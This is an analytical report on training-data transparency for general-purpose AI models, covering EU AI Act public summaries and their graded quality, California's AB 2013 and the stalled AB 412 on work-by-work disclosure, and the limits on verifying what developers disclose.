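In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model without calling it an EU summary.

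Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 metrics, each checking one thing, such as whether the developer gave contact details. An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important questions carry more weight. The scores count towards a transparency grade, for how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and a usefulness grade, for how easily people can find and understand it.

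The Swiss summary, for Apertus, got the highest grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The other three summaries each got a B+ for transparency and between a C+ and an A for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These grades are a decent measure of how well a developer filled in the form, but not of whether its answers are true, because Blankvoort and colleagues had access only to the documents and not to the datasets. Their scoring also counts optional questions as compulsory, so a poor grade does not prove a breach. A developer with few sources has less to explain. Bria AI, for example, stated that it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little, and it scored 100% for transparency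 on every section about data sources.

Small open projects had completed the form while some of the world's richest companies had not. In December 2025, Open Future pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed a code of practice acknowledging the duty but had published no meaningful summaries. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements.

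### What the largest developers have published

All six companies have since published summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries from all developers as of August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, later raised the count to 80 in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed 46 more models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to prompt publication than the duty itself, which had already been in force for a year.

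| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade | Models thought to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

AI Accountability Lab had not yet graded one of Anthropic's summaries and one of OpenAI's. Its list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be lawful if Sol is only a modest variation on Luna. Google describes whole families of models in a single document, which the lab criticises because it hides which data went into which model.

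OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI dated it September 2, the day before it put the model on the EU market. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't specify which of the many versions OpenAI used. The field for the most relevant domains lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", which is hard to reconcile with the top-10% rule. AI Accountability Lab had complained in August that no developer named the sites it crawled, so OpenAI was following common practice.

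OpenAI lists GPTBot as its only crawler and gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. GPTBot cannot account for the early years, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and introduced the crawler in 2023. The form leaves open how the earlier data was collected. When asked whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

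According to the summary, OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' privacy settings, and generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets, where those rules are available. This is useful to site owners because it suggests that blocking GPTBot may also keep out copies of their sites that reach OpenAI through Common Crawl. But someone who runs a patients' forum and wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on it will find only that OpenAI crawled "community and general-interest sites".

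AB 2013's twelve topics also include the sources of data, the dates of collection and the use of licences, so the EU forms give a rough idea of how much developers will disclose on them. xAI, like OpenAI, reports using both licensed and crawled data for Grok 4.5 but does not name the sites it crawled. Anthropic states that "some data was collected up to" a certain day, without giving a start date. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet AI Accountability Lab found no information in Anthropic's summaries about which domains it had scraped. The lab also found no mention of child sexual abuse material in xAI's section on removing illegal content.

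Even finding the summaries took the researchers a lot of work. OpenAI links to its own from a general help page about the AI Act, not from each model's documentation. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office run a single portal for all the summaries, where developers would also fill in the form. This would be cheap and would make missing summaries much easier to spot.

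### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether a particular work was in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the office can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. These powers should be enough to deal with a missing list of domains, since anyone reading the form can see the omission.

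The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned security. The other asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said, without naming them, that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

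By Virkkunen's account, a company that had published a thin summary and answered the informal questions would not have received a copyright request. The AI Office is still investigating compliance with the summary rule, according to AI Accountability Lab's tracker. The office's decision on whether to accept descriptions such as "region-specific portals" in place of domain names will probably matter more than how many of the 46 missing summaries it obtains, because developers have little reason to be more precise if such descriptions satisfy the rule.

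## Whether published summaries can protect the people whose data is used

Even a complete and honest summary may be of little use to the people whose work or personal details a developer has copied. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in the current approach: laws require too little information to meet their goals, authorities have few ways to check what developers disclose, and disclosure may not change what developers do.

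### What an illustrator could find out

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into five levels. At levels 1a and 1b the developer describes its data, and from 2a upwards it gives outsiders some access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an illustrator could learn about one drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its size, types, sources and cleaning | Whether the model learned from images like hers |
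| 1b | A description of the supply chain, such as who collected the data, when and under what licences | Which websites or companies might have supplied the drawing |
| 2a | Membership queries, which give a yes or no about one work | Whether the developer's search finds the drawing |
| 2b | A sample or other part of the data | Whether that part includes the drawing |
| 2c | All the data | Whether the drawing is there, and in how many copies |

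AB 2013 and the EU template stop at level 1. Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership queries, although they consider these the minimum people need to find out whether a developer used their work or likeness. They call this kind of mismatch the specification gap.

An illustrator who has posted a drawing on her own website and on a large art-sharing site might start with the AB 2013 statements to find out whether it was used for training. Google's statement covers all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube to Gemini, and says that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic's is more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

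An EU summary would help her more if the developer listed the domains it crawled. Her own website would be too small for the list, but the art-sharing site might be on it. If it were, she would know that the developer had copied something from that site, but not whether it had copied the fox.

With a membership query, she could ask whether her fox drawing was in the training data. A yes would strengthen her case if she asked for a licence fee or went to court. She still wouldn't know where the developer got its copy, whether the art-sharing site had licensed it, or whether her drawing influenced the foxes the model generates. Any influence it had would also stay in the model, as it would after a deletion request under Jernite and colleagues' contracts.

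An answer of no would leave more doubt than a yes, because the search might have missed a cropped or recoloured copy, or the developer might have deleted the files after training. Shen and colleagues call membership in a dataset a fuzzy concept, which is easiest to see with text. A search for exact phrases is simple to run, but it misses paraphrases, translations and even passages with a few typos.

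Other goals require more than a membership query. Someone who wants to know whether a dataset represents people like them needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that would give them limited information about the model, because a developer can correct for skewed data by giving under-represented examples more weight in training.

Shen and colleagues trace part of AB 2013's vagueness to lobbying. An early version required developers to provide "a description" of their datasets. After opponents objected that the bill was hard to comply with and did little to protect trade secrets, a committee reduced the requirement to "a high-level summary".

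### Why outsiders can't check a summary

The illustrator could also prompt the model for a fox in her style. If it never produces her drawing, that proves little, because a model can memorize a work without reproducing it when prompted. Even researchers who try to extract training data recover only some of it.

A close copy would be stronger evidence, but the original could have reached the model through either website or a dataset that someone else compiled. For text, even a perfect match doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages they had not been trained on by stitching together fragments of other text.

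Checking a whole summary is harder still. If a developer lists 50 public datasets, an outsider can download them and test whether the model predicts their text better than similar text it was not trained on. This can support the claim that the developer used what it listed. But to show that the developer left nothing out, the outsider would have to know what else to test for, and the missing item could be any book, forum or photo archive. Some facts also leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented or how much the developer paid the workers who labelled the data.

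Shen and colleagues suggest technical remedies. A site owner can plant a canary, a made-up item that a model could know only from that site, or hide a statistical watermark in their work. Both methods help only with data that crawlers have not yet collected, and a developer might remove the markers.

A developer could also use cryptography to commit to a fixed dataset before training and later prove that every training step used only that dataset. In principle this would rule out undisclosed training data, which no test of the finished model can do. But the methods are still too slow for large models, and they depend on exact matches, so a resized copy of an image would count as a different image.

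### The precedent of food labels

Supporters of disclosure laws, including LASST, often compare them to food labels, a comparison that Shen and colleagues think should worry those supporters. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still gave up on random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AI regulators start from a worse position, because nobody can yet test a trained model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice.

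In the food industry, competitors police some of each other's claims. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, accusing it of misleading buyers about how much pomegranate was in one of its drinks. AI companies could try similar suits under California law, but a company that challenged a rival's summary would invite questions about its own.

Developers also have a reason to say little. AB 2013's likely penalty is tiny compared with what Anthropic paid to settle the claims over its pirated books. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally break the disclosure law rather than give copyright holders evidence. The EU's much larger fines are a stronger deterrent to publishing nothing, but they do less to deter incomplete summaries as long as nobody can detect what is missing.

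Even accurate labels don't always change what companies sell. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company runs little risk by over-reporting an allergen. Google's "may include" works similarly. It covers almost any copyrighted work that might turn up later, and Google can write it without changing how it collects data.

Shen and colleagues also doubt that consumers will put much pressure on developers. Most people will not read detailed disclosures, and those who do may find that every capable model learned from the same web pages. That overlap is probably real for general chatbots but less so for image generators, where at least one developer, Bria AI, says it trains only on licensed data. Shen and colleagues would rather design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. The AI Accountability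 Lab's list of missing summaries shows what such groups can do with a standard form.

### California's attempt at work-by-work disclosure

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would have created something close to a right to membership queries. Under the final version, dated June 30, a copyright owner could have sent a developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of their works. The developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets and other records, using methods that could recognise cropped or resized copies, and send the owner a list of what it found. Each day of delay after that would have been a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000. Before suing, the owner would have had to give the developer 30 days' notice to fix the violation.

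The illustrator could have used this only if she had registered the fox with the US Copyright Office, even though copyright exists from the moment she draws it. More seriously, the bill required developers to keep the requests they received but not their training data, so a developer that had deleted its data could not search it.

The main argument for the bill was cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, points out that without the bill an artist can learn whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, which many artists cannot afford. To win, she may also have to show that the developer had access to the work, which is hard if few people have seen it. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that developers would benefit too, because telling an artist that her work was not used would protect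 them from unfounded claims, and telling her that it was used could lead to a licence.

The May version would have made developers keep a list of the copyrighted works they used. In its June letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, called compliance impossible, arguing that no usable register of such works exists. The Copyright Office offers no reliable way to search its records automatically, and someone may register a work after a developer has looked for it. Owners can also register photographs in groups, with little information about each one. In a post on Techdirt's *ab 412* page, EFF adds that a software company can register code without making it public.

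This was a strong objection to the May version. The June amendments addressed much of it by having the owner identify the work, so developers no longer had to look up everything they had collected. A practical problem remained, because a registration number does not show what a drawing looks like. The bill barred developers from demanding a copy good enough to train on, so the owner would probably have had to send a small or watermarked one.

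EFF also warned that only large companies could afford to comply, which would entrench them. The amendments also helped here, by limiting the final version to models in commercial use or likely to be, and by exempting those trained entirely on free public datasets or on licensed works. A start-up that crawls the web itself would have had no exemption, so EFF's warning seems fair for such companies.

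EFF's claim that copyright owners face no significant barriers to suing is less convincing. It cites more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, but these show only that some owners can sue. Industry opponents called the bill a "state-compelled prelitigation discovery regime", but that is what makes it attractive to an artist who cannot afford litigation. Some supporters wanted the bill to require more. Courtney Radsch, in Open Markets Institute's *Center for Journalism and Liberty at Open Markets Applauds California Assembly's Passing*, objected that creators would still bear the cost of detecting and challenging misuse.

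The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Senate's appropriations committee then held it back on August 13. The two-year session ended on August 31, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

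### Alternatives in Europe and elsewhere

Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes a less demanding option, a template that Open Future drafted with the Mozilla Foundation before the Commission wrote its own. Developers would identify their datasets, trace combined datasets back to their origins, and explain how they obtained and filtered the data, but they would not have to compile a register of copyrighted works. Open Future also responds to the worry about small firms, arguing that a list of sources would help start-ups find good data to license.

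The fuller template would still stop at level 1. But when a developer names a public dataset precisely, the illustrator could search it for the fox herself. For crawled, private and licensed data, she would have to rely on the developer's word.

Other governments have not gone as far as California's bill. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they use in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. More than 10,000 people signed, enough to require a government response. On August 27, 2026, the government replied that it was reviewing what information would help creators and what developers could reasonably provide. It said it would consider a legal duty as part of that work, but did not commit to one.

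In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) told a government consultation that such an act should cover the works in training data, companies' safety policies, and police and government demands for users' data. Japan has taken a softer approach. Its draft AI principle calls for openness about collection methods and traceable sources, according to the ODI, a British data institute. Like the California and EU laws, the principle concerns sources more than individual works.

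### Disclosing the reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would leave out the most important information, the developer's reasons for choosing them. For example, outsiders don't know how developers' crawlers find new pages or prioritise them for copying. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. People whose community is missing from the data need to know which rule excluded it before they can argue for a different one.

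Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 leading dataset creators for *Building Better Datasets*, and Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgements and trade-offs. Drawing on this work, Orr now argues that documentation written afterwards turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides the moments when someone could have chosen differently. The remedy is for developers to disclose how they built their datasets and why.

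A developer's filtering rules and crawling policy would be easier to check than a list of the dataset's contents. If a developer publishes the rule it used to filter images, outsiders can test it, as Birhane and colleagues did when they tried CLIP on an astronaut's portrait. Site owners can compare a stated crawling policy with their own server logs.

Reasons are much harder to verify. Even the whole dataset would not show whether a developer left out a forum to protect its users' privacy or because the posts were badly formatted. Companies would be tempted to give whichever reason sounds better. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes an example from the decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic could have bought the books it wanted, but it downloaded pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". No company would volunteer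 that reason in a public summary. For Orr's remedy to work, a regulator would need the power to read what a developer's staff wrote at the time and compare it with the published account.
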